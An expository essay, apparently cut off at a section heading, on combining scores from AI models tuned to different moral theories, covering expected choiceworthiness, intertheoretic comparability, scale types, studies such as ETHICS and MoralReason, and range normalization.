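# Combining the scores of AI models tuned to different moral theories: comparability, normalization and effective weight

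## Models tuned to one moral theory, and the sum that combines them

Moral theories conflict on what people ought to do, and neither philosophers nor the public have settled which is right. A developer who wants an AI system to weigh moral considerations can build in one theory or several. In a system with several, one model scores the available options by utilitarianism, another scores them by deontology, and a formula combines the scores into a single verdict. The formula comes from the philosophical literature on moral uncertainty, which is about how people should act when they do not know which moral theory is correct.

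Utilitarianism judges an act by its effect on everyone's well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* sets out the classic form, in which an act is right if and only if it produces a larger surplus of good over bad than anything else the agent could have done, with pleasure as the only good and pain as the only bad. Later utilitarians have replaced pleasure with the satisfaction of preferences or a broader notion of welfare. All these versions compare amounts of good, so a utilitarian can meaningfully say that one option is far better than another, or only slightly better.

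Deontology judges choices by whether they conform to moral norms, and classes them as required, forbidden or permitted. Its most familiar forms forbid some choices no matter how good their consequences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). In the standard illustration, a surgeon could save five patients dying of organ failure by killing one healthy patient and transplanting the organs. If the killing would have no other effects that matter, a utilitarian has to approve of it, while a deontologist of the familiar kind forbids it.

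The two theories also disagree about lying, a more everyday case. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on the moral consistency of language models, contrasts the deontologist, who considers a lie wrong in itself because it breaks a universal rule of truthfulness, with the utilitarian, who considers a lie justified if the truth would do harm. Virtue ethics, the third theory that AI researchers commonly include, focuses on the agent's character, and a virtue ethicist might try to balance honesty against the virtue of protecting others.

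### Training a model on a single theory

A framework-tuned model is one that a developer has trained or prompted to judge actions by one moral theory. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained such language models for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They took 680 two-action dilemmas from an existing collection, using only those on which human annotators had disagreed about the better action. They then prompted Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial language model, to reason through every dilemma under each theory and choose an action. Its choices became the labels, with 1 for an action that aligns with the theory and 0 for one that does not. In one dilemma, a soldier faces a wounded enemy who cannot fight now but soon will. Killing him is labeled 1 for utilitarianism, and refusing to kill him is labeled 1 for deontology and virtue ethics.

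An and Du trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts towards the answers with higher rewards. They ran it three times on the same small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, once for each theory. An answer received 3 points if it chose the action labelled 1, lost 1 point if it chose the other action, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. Words typical of the theory added up to 2 points. An and Du kept only the 171 dilemmas on which the three theories did not all agree, trained on 119 of these and tested on 50 others, using a prompt that mentioned no theory.

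The results differ by theory. An and Du give each model an alignment score for each of three theories, and the three scores sum to 1. Before this training, the scores were 0.207 for utilitarianism, 0.207 for deontology and 0.586 for virtue ethics. The utilitarian run raised the utilitarian score to 0.964. The deontological run raised the deontological score to 0.657 by the halfway point, but the score then fell. The virtue ethics run brought no improvement.

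An and Du convert the raw agreement rates into shares with a function called a softmax, so a score of 0.964 does not mean that the model chose the utilitarian action in 96 per cent of the dilemmas. Depending on a setting called the temperature, the softmax can greatly widen the gaps between the rates. (At a temperature of 1, three raw rates between 0 and 1 could never give one theory a share above about 0.58.) The reported figures are also somewhat inflated because they are the best that each run reached on the test dilemmas, and the labels reflect one language model's interpretation of each theory. Even so, for two of the three theories, training clearly changed which actions the model preferred in dilemmas it had not seen.

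An and Du keep their models separate. In the earlier *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) fine-tuned an older language model separately on utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical data, then combined the three outputs with a formula that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet implemented. The method of combination matters only where the models disagree. In about three-quarters of An and Du's 680 dilemmas, all three theories favour the same action, so any set of positive weights would select it.

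### Credence, choiceworthiness and the formula

The formula takes two kinds of number. One is credence, the weight between 0 and 1 that the system's designer gives to a theory. The credences of all the theories sum to 1. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, interpret credence as a degree of belief that the theory is correct. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, interpret it as a share of support. For example, if half of a population prefers a deontological evaluation and half a consequentialist one, each theory has a credence of 0.5. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, allow designers to set credences from personal conviction or from a survey of the people concerned. Takeshita and colleagues gave their three theories equal weight because a survey of philosophers had found roughly equal support for them (32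 per cent for consequentialism, 31 for deontology and 37 for virtue ethics).

Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons that a theory gives for choosing an option. A theory may express it as a number, with higher numbers for more choiceworthy options, or may only rank the options.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is the rule of choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted sum. For an option *a*, with Cᵢ as the credence in theory *i* and CWᵢ(*a*) as the choiceworthiness of *a* on that theory, the sum is

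EC(*a*) = Σᵢ Cᵢ × CWᵢ(*a*)

A simpler policy than adding up scores is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. MacAskill and colleagues call this policy My Favorite Theory, and their main objection is that its verdicts depend on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist view, then splits the 0.6 equally between two slightly different versions of utilitarianism. The non-consequentialist view now has the highest credence, so the policy recommends a different act, even though both versions of utilitarianism oppose it. The same would happen in a system that followed its highest-credence model if a developer replaced one utilitarian model with two near-copies, each with half the credence, whereas a weighted sum of the models' scores would hardly change.

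The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended the policy by counting two theories as versions of one only if the decision-maker is certain never to meet a case in which they prescribe different acts. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this criterion divides theories so finely that even the favourite has almost no credence. In their example, the favourite has 2 per cent and overrides 98 rivals that have 1 per cent each, although the rivals all prescribe the same act in the case at hand.

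Another policy is to choose the option most likely to be right, whichever theory makes it so. This removes the counting problem but ignores how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor who is evenly divided on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters morally. Two of her options are permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. She can be certain that the third option is not the best, but it still looks like the sensible hedge. Only a rule that accounts for degrees of wrongness as well as credences can recommend it.

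That argument shows that stakes matter, but not that one should multiply them by credences and add the results. MacAskill and colleagues justify the sum by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where the standard rule is to maximize expected value. One objection is that moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily, so it makes no sense to speak of a chance that utilitarianism is true. They reply with the example of a bet that pays one dollar if the thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. Whether it is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, but someone who has not worked it out should still pay up to ten cents for the bet. The analogy works well if credence is a degree of belief, but it does not apply if credence is a share of public support, and the case for the weighted sum then has to come from some idea of fair representation.

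MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC only where every theory supplies meaningful differences in choiceworthiness and those differences are comparable between theories. The doctor's case relies on this comparability, since it compares "slightly wrong" on one view with "extremely wrong" on another. Gustafsson and Torpman think no such comparison is possible.

### Four options and two sets of scores

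The following example and its numbers are invented. An AI assistant has four options for responding to someone who is about to make a costly decision. A utilitarian model scores them by expected benefit. A deontological model gives 1 to a permissible option and 0 to an impermissible one. Each theory has a credence of 0.5.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
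| (a) A lie that averts a large loss | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| (b) The truth plus an offer of help | 10 | 1 | 5.5 |
| (c) Silence | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| (d) A pointless lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Option (a) wins by 50 to 5.5, even though the deontological model rules it out. Deontology and utilitarianism have equal credence, but the deontological scores can add at most half a point to any option.

Whether that result means anything depends on what kind of scale the scores are on. The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the usual classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Different sets of numbers can describe the same quantity equally well. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the example of length, which can legitimately be measured in inches or centimetres. Stevens classified each scale by the ways its numbers can be converted while still describing the same quantity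 equally well.

On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. If the utilitarian scores were ordinal, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would describe the theory just as well as 100, 10, 5 and 0. Using 4, 3, 2 and 1 would make the weighted sums of (a) and (b) equal, at 2 each. MEC therefore gives no definite answer for ordinal scores until someone adds a rule for turning ranks into numbers.

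An interval scale also fixes the relative size of the gaps between scores. In the example, the gap between (a) and (b) is 90 and the gap between (b) and (c) is 5, so the first is eighteen times the second. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number *k* and adding any constant *c*, so that each CW becomes *k* × CW + *c*, preserves this ratio. Doubling the utilitarian scores and adding 7, for example, gives 207, 27, 17 and 7, with gaps of 180 and 10. The theory's ranking of the options also stays the same, because the constant cancels out and the difference between any two scores is multiplied by *k*, which keeps its sign. Ecoffet and Lehman make the same point about preferences in general: if they satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, a numerical function can represent them, and every rescaling of this form represents the same preferences.

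MoralReason contains a rescaling of this type. Its labels are 1 and 0, and its rewards for the corresponding choices are 3 and −1 (each label multiplied by 4, minus 1). Both pairs represent the same judgement, but a developer who used the rewards instead of the labels in a weighted sum would give that theory four times as much influence.

A ratio scale, such as length, also has a zero that is not arbitrary, so its values can be rescaled only by multiplication. MEC does not need a natural zero to combine theories. Adding 1,000 to every deontological score in the example raises every option's sum by 500, and (a) still beats (b) by 44.5. The theories' scores lack a common unit, which MEC does need. Such a unit is available under the condition MacAskill and colleagues call unit-comparability, which holds when the difference between two options on one theory can be expressed as a multiple of the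 difference between two options on another.

Multiplying one model's scores can change the combined choice. If the deontological model gives 1,000 to a permissible option instead of 1, its ranking and the ratios between its gaps stay the same, so by the rule for interval scales it still expresses the same theory. But the weighted sums are now 50 for (a), 505 for (b), 502.5 for (c) and 0 for (d), so the assistant tells the truth and offers help. With both credences still at 0.5, the assistant lies if the multiplier is below 90 and tells the truth if it is above 90. The multiplier changes each theory's effective weight, meaning its influence on the combined verdict. Silence doesn't win at any positive multiplier, because it ties with (b) on the deontological scores and scores lower on the utilitarian ones.

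Ecoffet and Lehman describe the same problem with units: if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's in "micro-utils", the second theory gets undue weight. The problem here is harder, because utils and micro-utils have a known conversion rate, while an amount of welfare and a mark of permissibility do not. A multiplier of 1,000 is also not obviously absurd. Szabo and Modgil observe that a deontological ban on torture is absolute, so its negative score may be an order of magnitude larger than the one consequentialism assigns to the same act. Someone who thinks of lying in those terms will consider the original scores of 0 and 1 distorted, while a utilitarian will consider the multiplied scores distorted. The scores themselves don't show which scaling, if any, is justified.

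## What each model's score measures, and whether the scores can share a unit

A trained model's scores depend on what its training rewarded. One model may learn to rank outcomes, while another learns to sort acts into permissible and impermissible. Both produce numbers, which can be added in a weighted sum even if they measure different things. A developer looking for a common unit therefore has to determine what each model's scores measure and whether the theories themselves share a unit.

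### Scores learned from rankings

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. The networks trained on it in that paper are small by today's standards, but the dataset still matters because Takeshita and colleagues built their three models on it and newer datasets use the same kind of label. In *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset, each utilitarian example is a pair of similar situations, as in ETHICS, labeled to show which one yields greater well-being.

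For the utilitarian part of ETHICS, crowd workers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant each would be for the person in it. One pair sets eating a sour apple against eating a detergent pod. Seven other workers repeated each ranking, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the rankings that a majority confirmed, about 23,000 pairs in all. A neural network then reads one scenario at a time and outputs a single number, U. Wherever people preferred scenario s₁ to scenario s₂, training reduces the loss

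−log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ converts the gap between the two scores into a value between 0 and 1 that approaches 1 as the gap widens in the right direction. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 for a gap of 2 in the right direction and to 0.02 for a gap of 4, and it rises to 2.13 for a gap of 2 in the wrong direction.

Only the gap enters the formula, so adding a constant to every U makes no difference. But once the network ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every U lowers the loss on every pair, so training keeps stretching the scale. The stretching is limited by the length of the run, a penalty on large weights in the network, and any pairs the network still gets wrong. Two networks can therefore learn the same ranking on very different scales, and the one whose pairs were easier to separate will tend to have the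 wider scale. Hendrycks and colleagues did not intend the scale to carry meaning. They trained on rankings partly because utilities are fixed only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant, and partly because similarly good scenarios are hard to label on a coarse numerical scale.

The loss also makes the gaps between scores a weaker measure of differences in welfare. The size of a gap reflects how reliably one scenario ranks above the other, whereas on an interval scale of welfare, a gap twice as large would represent twice the difference in welfare. Nearly everyone would rather win $101 than $100, so training on such pairs pushes the two scores apart even though the difference in welfare is trivial.

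Scores from RoBERTa-large, one of the trained networks, show that the gaps can be far out of proportion to differences in welfare. The network ranked 79.5 per cent of the ordinary test pairs correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. It gave 8.8 to saving 1,000 lives and 9.338 to saving a million. It also gave 0.2 to "My cup is half full" and −1.7 to "My cup is half empty", a gap more than three times as large. The small gap between the two rescues may partly reflect the labels, since the workers judged how pleasant a scenario was for the person in it, and a rescuer's own pleasure presumably levels off, whereas a utilitarian would count the people rescued. A larger network would probably make fewer obvious mistakes, but the ranking loss would still not train it to match the size of a gap to an amount of welfare.

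### Permissibility as a probability, and virtue as a word

The deontological part of ETHICS deals with requests and roles. In one example, someone who is asked to walk the dog replies that it had a walk 30 minutes ago (a reasonable excuse) or that the neighbours don't walk theirs (an unreasonable one). In another, a high-school teacher has a duty to give students feedback but not to cook them dinner. Hendrycks and colleagues kept an example only if at least four of five workers agreed on its label. The network outputs the probability that an excuse or duty is reasonable. For virtue ethics, the network receives a scenario and a character trait, and outputs the probability that the person in the scenario shows the trait.

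Takeshita and colleagues turned these outputs into choiceworthiness scores differently for each theory. For utilitarianism, they used the network's raw U. For deontology, they put "I am a human" before a description of the act, following the format of the role examples, and used the probability that the act was permissible. For virtue ethics, they collected the trait words from the training data and looked them up in SenticNet, a lexicon that records how positive or negative a word is, which left 695 words. Their model tested the act against each word, and they used the sentiment of the best-fitting word as the score.

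The virtue score therefore depends on how positive the best-fitting word is, not on how well it fits. If the network rates "brave" only slightly above "reckless" as a description of an act, the act gets the full sentiment score of "brave", and a tiny change in the network's output would give it the score of "reckless" instead. A weighted sum of the three raw scores would add a certainty about rankings, a certainty about permissibility and the sentiment of a word.

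### Why a probability of wrongness is not a degree of wrongness

A perfect classifier would give the same probability, close to 1, to the judgements that stealing a pen is wrong and that murder is wrong, because both are clear cases. The probability measures how certain the classification is, so it cannot be used to compare how grave the two wrongs are.

The difference shows in outputs that Hendrycks and colleagues report from a network trained on commonsense morality, a classifier of the same type as the deontological one. It gave a probability of 99.7 per cent that "I kicked my dog" was wrong, and 97 per cent that "I converted human bodies into atoms for paperclips" was wrong. If these figures were degrees of wrongness, kicking a dog would be the worse act. The probabilities also shifted with morally irrelevant details. For a sentence about advising a woman to be sterilized "to improve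 the gene pool", the probability was 55 per cent when her name was Lauren and 46 per cent when it was Ruth.

If a system assigns a probability to deontology forbidding an act, that probability can be used to calculate an expected score. Where *p* is the probability and *s* is how seriously wrong the act would be if forbidden, the expected deontological score is −*p* × *s*. A white lie that is wrong with probability 0.95 and has a severity of 1 scores −0.95, while a killing in disputed self-defence with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 1,000 scores −600. A developer who uses *p* alone in effect gives every wrong the same severity, and so ranks the white lie as worse than the killing.

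Probabilities also don't preserve the ratios between gaps. Most classifiers first compute an unbounded number and then pass it through σ. Suppose three acts get the numbers 0, 1 and 3. Their probabilities are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.95, so the two gaps are almost equal. If a developer halves the temperature, a setting that divides the numbers before the conversion, they become 0, 2 and 6, and the probabilities become 0.50, 0.88 and 0.998. The first gap is now more than three times the second. The order of the acts hasn't changed, so a developer can safely use only the order from such probabilities, and that order ranks the acts by the classifier's certainty.

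Takeshita and colleagues state that a probability is not a choiceworthiness and that deontology typically supplies only a ranking, so they treat the deontological output as ordinal. They describe two ways to do this. The first keeps the order of the probabilities, so 0.8 and 0.6 get different ranks. The second sets a threshold, such as 0.5, and treats everything above it as equal. The threshold is closer to a theory that only sorts acts into kinds. Keeping the full order ranks one wrong act below another merely because the network gives it a higher probability of being wrong.

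### Changing a model's confidence

A developer can also get a probability from a general language model by making it choose between two answers. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues did this with 32 open models from six families in *Dropouts in Confidence* (2026). Their scenarios follow the Moral Machine, a survey experiment in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. They generated 1,000 scenarios for each of nine moral dimensions, such as more people against fewer or younger people against older. They began every answer with the word "Case" and compared the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next word. They measured confidence as the squared difference between the two probabilities, which is 0 for an even split and 1 for certainty.

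Confidence depended more on the model than on the moral question. Most Gemma models were highly confident throughout, while Llama models tended to be much less confident. Human respondents in the original survey had a strong preference for saving more people and a weak one between swerving and staying on course, but most of the language models were about equally confident on both. If a developer tuned a Gemma model for utilitarianism and a Llama model for deontology, and read their confidence as the strength of moral reasons, the utilitarian scores would probably be more spread out. Utilitarianism would then have a greater effective weight simply because Gemma models are more confident. Kwon and colleagues did not test models tuned to moral theories. Starting from one base model, as An and Du did, should reduce the problem.

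Kwon and colleagues then applied dropout to the models, which randomly sets to zero some of the weights that determine how strongly each part of a text influences the rest. Developers normally use dropout in training, but they used it while the models were answering, at rates of 5 and 10 per cent. On 10,000 further scenarios, they measured the distance between each model's preferences on the nine dimensions and those of the human respondents. At the 10 per cent rate, the distance fell for 24 of the 32 models and rose for seven. It fell from 0.703 to 0.550 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 1.808 to 1.300 for Qwen3-1.7B, but rose from 0.958 to 1.066 for Qwen2.5-14B.

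Kwon and colleagues credit the improvement to lower overconfidence, which is a broader claim than their measurements support. Uncertainty rose when a model's answers were pooled across all scenarios, but the average uncertainty within a single scenario hardly changed. So the models were about as sure of each answer as before, and their answers depended more on the scenario. Dropout may have weakened a tendency to choose the same case number regardless of who was in the road.

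Random noise with no moral content could shift the models' choices, and for anyone who wants to use confidence as a moral score, this matters more than the cause. Closer agreement with average human preferences would not make the numbers better measures of a theory either, because a faithful utilitarian model should disagree with the average respondent in some cases.

A score can also come from asking a language model for a rating. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues asked GPT-3 to rate how pleasant scenarios were from 1 to 10. They gave it five sample ratings, such as 7 for a walk in the park and 5 for a walk in the parking lot, which they described as somewhat arbitrary. GPT-3 ordered 73.7 per cent of the ordinary test pairs correctly, close to the results of smaller networks trained on the data. A rating scale can evidently produce a usable order, but the sample ratings also determine how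 much of the scale the model uses. Different samples for a second theory would give that theory's scores a different spread.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how prompts affect verdicts given in words, using 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four language models assigned the blame in each case to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail altered 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, about as many as repeating the same question did. Retelling the conflict from another point of view altered 24.3 per cent. Changing the format of the request, such as whether the explanation came before the verdict, had the largest effect. On 1,200 selected cases, verdicts from different structured prompts agreed only 67.6 per cent of the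 time.

That sample contained equal numbers of each kind of verdict, so it had an unusually large share of "no one at fault" cases. Those cases were the least stable, so verdicts might be more stable in ordinary use. Numerical ratings might also behave differently from verdicts. Still, a developer who gives the utilitarian and deontological models differently structured prompts cannot assume that the difference between their scores comes from the theories.

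### The argument that moral theories have no common unit

Even if these problems were solved and every model's scores matched its theory exactly, the scores might not share a unit. A weighted sum requires intertheoretic comparisons, which are claims about how a gap in value under one theory compares with a gap under another. The argument against such comparisons is as follows.

1. To add scores across theories, one must know how large a gap on one theory is relative to a gap on another.
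2. A theory that ranks options and gambles fixes its scores only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.
3. Nothing outside the theories fixes the multipliers.
4. The relative size of gaps on different theories is therefore undefined, and so is the ranking by weighted sum.

In *Does MITE Make Right?*, the philosopher Brian Hedden presses this argument against MEC, which he calls "maximize intertheoretic expectation", using two theories that seem as comparable as any could be. Both hold that only happiness matters, but Totalism ranks worlds by total happiness and Averagism by average happiness. In his example, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness from *x* to *x*/2. If each theory's score is simply its total or average, the policy gains 6 billion × *x* on Totalism and loses *x*/2 on Averagism. MEC then recommends the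 policy unless the odds in favour of Averagism are better than 12 billion to one.

Multiplying every Averagist score by a large number would avoid that result, but someone has to choose the number. With a multiplier of 12 billion, a person evenly divided between the theories is indifferent when the new population is 24 billion. With a multiplier of 24 billion, the same person is indifferent at 36 billion. The multiplier therefore sets the population at which Totalism starts to prevail, and Hedden argues that nothing in either theory could determine which multiplier to use.

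Economists face a similar problem when they compare one person's welfare with another's. Hedden thinks they are better placed because human bodies are alike. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, they plausibly suffer about equally. He sees no obvious counterpart for moral theories. Two framework-tuned models may share an architecture, but a developer can't infer from that how much a lie matters on each theory.

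### Ways to find a common unit

Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli look for the missing multiplier in cases where theories agree. Suppose one view counts only human welfare and another counts the welfare of all sentient creatures. They agree about humans, so it is natural to assume that rescuing a person is worth the same on both. Say the rescue scores 10 on the first view and 4 on the second, while reforming a farm scores 0 and 20. Multiplying the second view's scores by 2.5 makes the rescue scores equal and raises the farm reform's score to 50. MEC then ranks the farm reform above the rescue whenever credence in the second view is above 0.2.

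This works well if the theories agree about the size of every gap in the shared region. Suppose two theories both condemn breaking a promise and praise a rescue, but the rescue matters twice as much as the promise on one theory and equally on the other. Matching the theories on promises gives one multiplier, and matching them on rescues gives another that differs by a factor of two. Utilitarianism and deontology may both condemn a pointless lie, but for reasons so different that their agreement is weak evidence that they agree on how wrong it is. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney therefore looks for classes of theories whose shared principles are strong enough to support comparisons, and does not attempt a general method.

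Sepielli has also suggested using blame to compare theories. If two theories recommend the same amount of blame for an act, perhaps the reasons against the act are equally strong on both. Hedden objects that theories can differ about blame for reasons unrelated to how wrong the act is. One theory may imply that nobody ever deserves blame, because people lack the kind of free will that blame requires. For some consequentialists, how much to blame someone depends on what the blame would achieve, so a serious wrong could call for very little.

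Stefan Riedener has developed another approach, which takes the scale from choices under moral uncertainty. Economists infer how much a person values an outcome from the gambles the person would accept, provided that the choices satisfy certain axioms. In the same way, preferences between options that are good on one theory and bad on another can fix the multiplier between the theories. The four-option example from the previous section shows how. The lie that averts a large loss beats the truthful offer by 90 on the utilitarian scores and loses by 1 on the deontological ones. If *p* is the threshold credence, meaning the credence in deontology at which the choice switches from the lie to the truth, the deontological multiplier *k* must satisfy

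(1 − *p*) × 90 = *p* × *k*, so *k* = 90 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

A threshold of 0.5 gives the same multiplier of 90 as before. For someone who thinks a 10 per cent credence in deontology is enough to rule out the lie, the multiplier is 810.

Hedden objects that any approach of this kind assumes part of what MEC was meant to deliver. People wanted to use MEC's formula to work out what to do under moral uncertainty, but here they must already have some judgements about that. At best, he says, the formula can extend a smaller set of such judgements to a larger one. That defeats the philosopher's aim of deriving the comparisons from the theories, but it may be enough for a developer. She can state what the system should do in a few clear cases, derive a multiplier from each and check whether the multipliers match. If they don't, either the judgements or the models' scores are at fault. However, the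 multiplier she ends up with expresses her own view of how to hedge between theories, and a user with different views has no reason to defer to it.

MacAskill and colleagues deny that a theory consists only of its ranking of options and the ratios between the gaps in that ranking. On the universal-scale view, choiceworthiness is a single quantity that exists independently of any theory, and each theory assigns amounts of it to options, much as rival theories in physics can assign different masses to the same body. Two people could then agree on every ranking and ratio but still disagree, because one thinks everything matters twice as much as the other does. If this is right, premise 2 of the argument for incomparability is false. But the view gives developers little help with measuring the absolute amounts, because a network trained on rankings receives no information about them and philosophers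 seldom specify them when stating a theory.

### If the comparisons fail

If comparisons between theories are impossible, Gustafsson and Torpman's policy of following the theory with the most credence is appealing because it never compares theories' scores. Hedden, who also rejects such comparisons, finds the policy implausible. If a person were 51 per cent confident that an act is slightly better than the alternative and 49 per cent confident that it is monstrous, the policy would recommend the act.

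That case is less decisive than it looks, because comparing "slightly better" on one view with "monstrous" on another is already an intertheoretic comparison. Hedden acknowledges this and grants such talk only for the sake of argument. Someone who accepts the argument for incomparability can therefore deny that the description of the case is coherent. Most people will find it easier to believe that the case makes sense. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* defends that side under the name "comparativism", the view that a decision should take into account both how probable each theory is and how much is at stake on it.

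Hedden goes further and suggests dropping the search for a formula. He thinks MEC, or something close to it, is the only serious candidate, so its failure casts doubt on the whole project. *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016) adds a separate reason, which is that moral ignorance differs from factual ignorance. Some ordinary facts are beyond anyone's reach, and people who act badly because they didn't know them deserve no blame, like a doctor who could not have known that a pill was poisonous. Hedden argues that anyone who thinks hard enough can in principle discover moral truths, so moral ignorance does not excuse in the same way, and there is less need for a special rule about how to act under it.

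This second argument is weak against a system in which credence represents a share of public support. Such a system combines theories because the people it serves disagree, and they will still disagree even if each of them could in principle discover the truth. The theories' scores still lack a shared unit, however credence is interpreted.

In 2020, Jennifer Carr proposed keeping the expected-value calculation but assigning credence to narrower moral hypotheses instead of moral theories, so that no comparison between theories is needed. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* replies that the real difficulty was always to justify the comparisons, which is as much a problem for hypotheses as for theories, but that Carr's method can still be put into practice. In an AI system, Carr's change would move the problem into the hypotheses. If a model weighs "this lie is as bad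 as losing a day's pay" against "this lie is as bad as losing a year's pay", the hypotheses already contain a common unit, and somebody has to defend those hypotheses.

### Absolute prohibitions and other judgements that a finite score cannot express

A finite score cannot represent an absolute prohibition, even if the theories share a unit. With equal credences and a penalty of 1,000 for lying, a lie that brings a utilitarian gain of more than 1,000 still scores higher overall than not lying, and a larger finite penalty only raises the gain required.

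A penalty of minus infinity is too strong. Any positive credence multiplied by minus infinity is still minus infinity, so a system with a credence of 0.001 in the absolutist theory would obey the prohibition as strictly as a system certain of that theory. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Also, if every available option carries some small chance of breaking the rule, every option scores minus infinity, and the sum cannot rank them.

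Lexical priority avoids infinite numbers by comparing options on the more important consideration first and using the less important one only to break ties. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, built two kinds of lexical priority into a program that they tested on decisions for an automated library. One is a list of forbidden states that no benefit can outweigh. The other is a ranking of benefits into classes, in which any gain in a higher class beats every gain in a lower one. In their illustration, a holiday in Hawaii belongs to a higher class than an apple, so no number of apples can match it. Their program compares arguments for and against each action from the standpoint of its possible outcomes, and does not add the theories' scores.

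Lexical priority does not remove fanaticism from a combined verdict, because the prohibition comes first whether the theory behind it has a credence of 0.9 or 0.01. Lexical priority also works badly with a classifier's output. In the four-option example, telling the truth and staying silent were both permissible, so the deontological scores tied and the utilitarian scores could settle the choice. A classifier might instead give telling the truth a 0.98 probability of being permissible and staying silent 0.99. Silence would then win, even though telling the truth has the higher utilitarian score and deontology permits it. Because such probabilities almost never tie exactly, the deontological model would decide nearly every case.

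A threshold would restore the ties. Kolker and colleagues, following the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, point out that forbidding every act with any chance of breaking a rule would be far too restrictive. The common suggestion is to forbid an act only if that chance is above some threshold. Philosophers disagree about where the threshold should lie, and if it rises with the benefits of the act, the theory begins to turn into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. A developer could also take the prohibition out of the sum, and remove forbidden options before scoring only if credence in the prohibiting theory is high enough. That avoids fanaticism at low credences, but behaviour changes suddenly when the credence crosses the required level.

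Hedden raises a related problem about supererogatory acts, which are good but not required. On many deontological theories, giving a kidney to a stranger is better than keeping it, but keeping it is permissible. If giving scores higher, a rule that requires the highest-scoring act makes giving a duty, and if the two acts score the same, the scores no longer represent giving as better. Hedden concludes that MEC cannot guide anyone who gives such theories some credence. A less drastic response would be to record permissibility separately from the score, but a classifier that outputs one probability has already combined the two.

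### Three faults that need different remedies

When two models' scores are not comparable, any of three faults may be responsible, and rescaling can fix only some of them.

A model's scores can misrepresent the theory it was tuned to. RoBERTa-large assigned a higher utility to winning $100,000 than to winning $101,101, and multiplying its scores by a positive number doesn't correct that error. Bad labels cause the same fault, but it is harder to see. Takeshita and colleagues note that non-specialists labelled the ETHICS dataset, and that its utilitarian labels concern the well-being of one person in the scenario instead of everyone affected. The remedy is better training data and tests on cases where the theory's answer is clear. A developer can run these tests on each model separately, before considering whether the scores can share a unit.

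Training can also lose a unit that two theories share. The human-welfare view and the view that includes all sentient creatures share a unit, but two networks trained separately on ranked pairs would have unrelated scales. The developer can recover the unit by giving both networks the same cases about humans and looking for one multiplier that makes the gaps between their scores match in every case. If each case needs a different multiplier, training has also distorted the gaps, and the networks need labels that state amounts of welfare. Forcing the two sets of scores to have the same spread would be a mistake here, because more really is at stake in farming on the view that counts animals.

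A prohibition on lying and a quantity of welfare may have no common unit. If they don't, more data and better calibration cannot reveal the correct multiplier for converting one score into the other, because no correct multiplier exists. A developer who chooses one is then deciding how much influence each theory should have, and has to defend that decision as fair.

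## Range normalization

Range normalization gives each theory's best option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0, and keeps the other options in proportion between them. If min and max are a theory's lowest and highest scores over the reference set, meaning the options that the developer includes in the calculation, the rescaled score of an option *a* is

R(*a*) = (CW(*a*) − min) / (max − min)

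MEC then adds up the rescaled scores, weighted by credence. An added constant cancels out in the subtractions and a positive multiplier cancels out in the division, so an interval scale's arbitrary zero point and unit no longer affect the result. For example, An and Du's labels of 1 and 0 and their rewards of 3 and −1 both become 1 and 0. If training stretched a network's scores, the stretching doesn't give that network more influence on the total. Rescaling preserves the ratios between gaps, including any errors in them.

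In the four-option example, the utilitarian scores shrink by a factor of 100, while the deontological scores already run from 0 to 1.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A lie that averts a large loss | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (b) The truth plus an offer of help | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| (c) Silence | 0.05 | 1 | 0.525 |
| (d) A pointless lie | 0 | 0 | 0 |

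The assistant now tells the truth and offers help, whereas with the raw scores it lied. The result is close, because the gap between (a) and (b) is 0.9 on the utilitarian scores and 1 on the deontological ones. The assistant still lies if the credence in deontology, *p*, is below 0.474, the solution to (1 − *p*) × 0.9 = *p* × 1.

### Equal stakes for every theory

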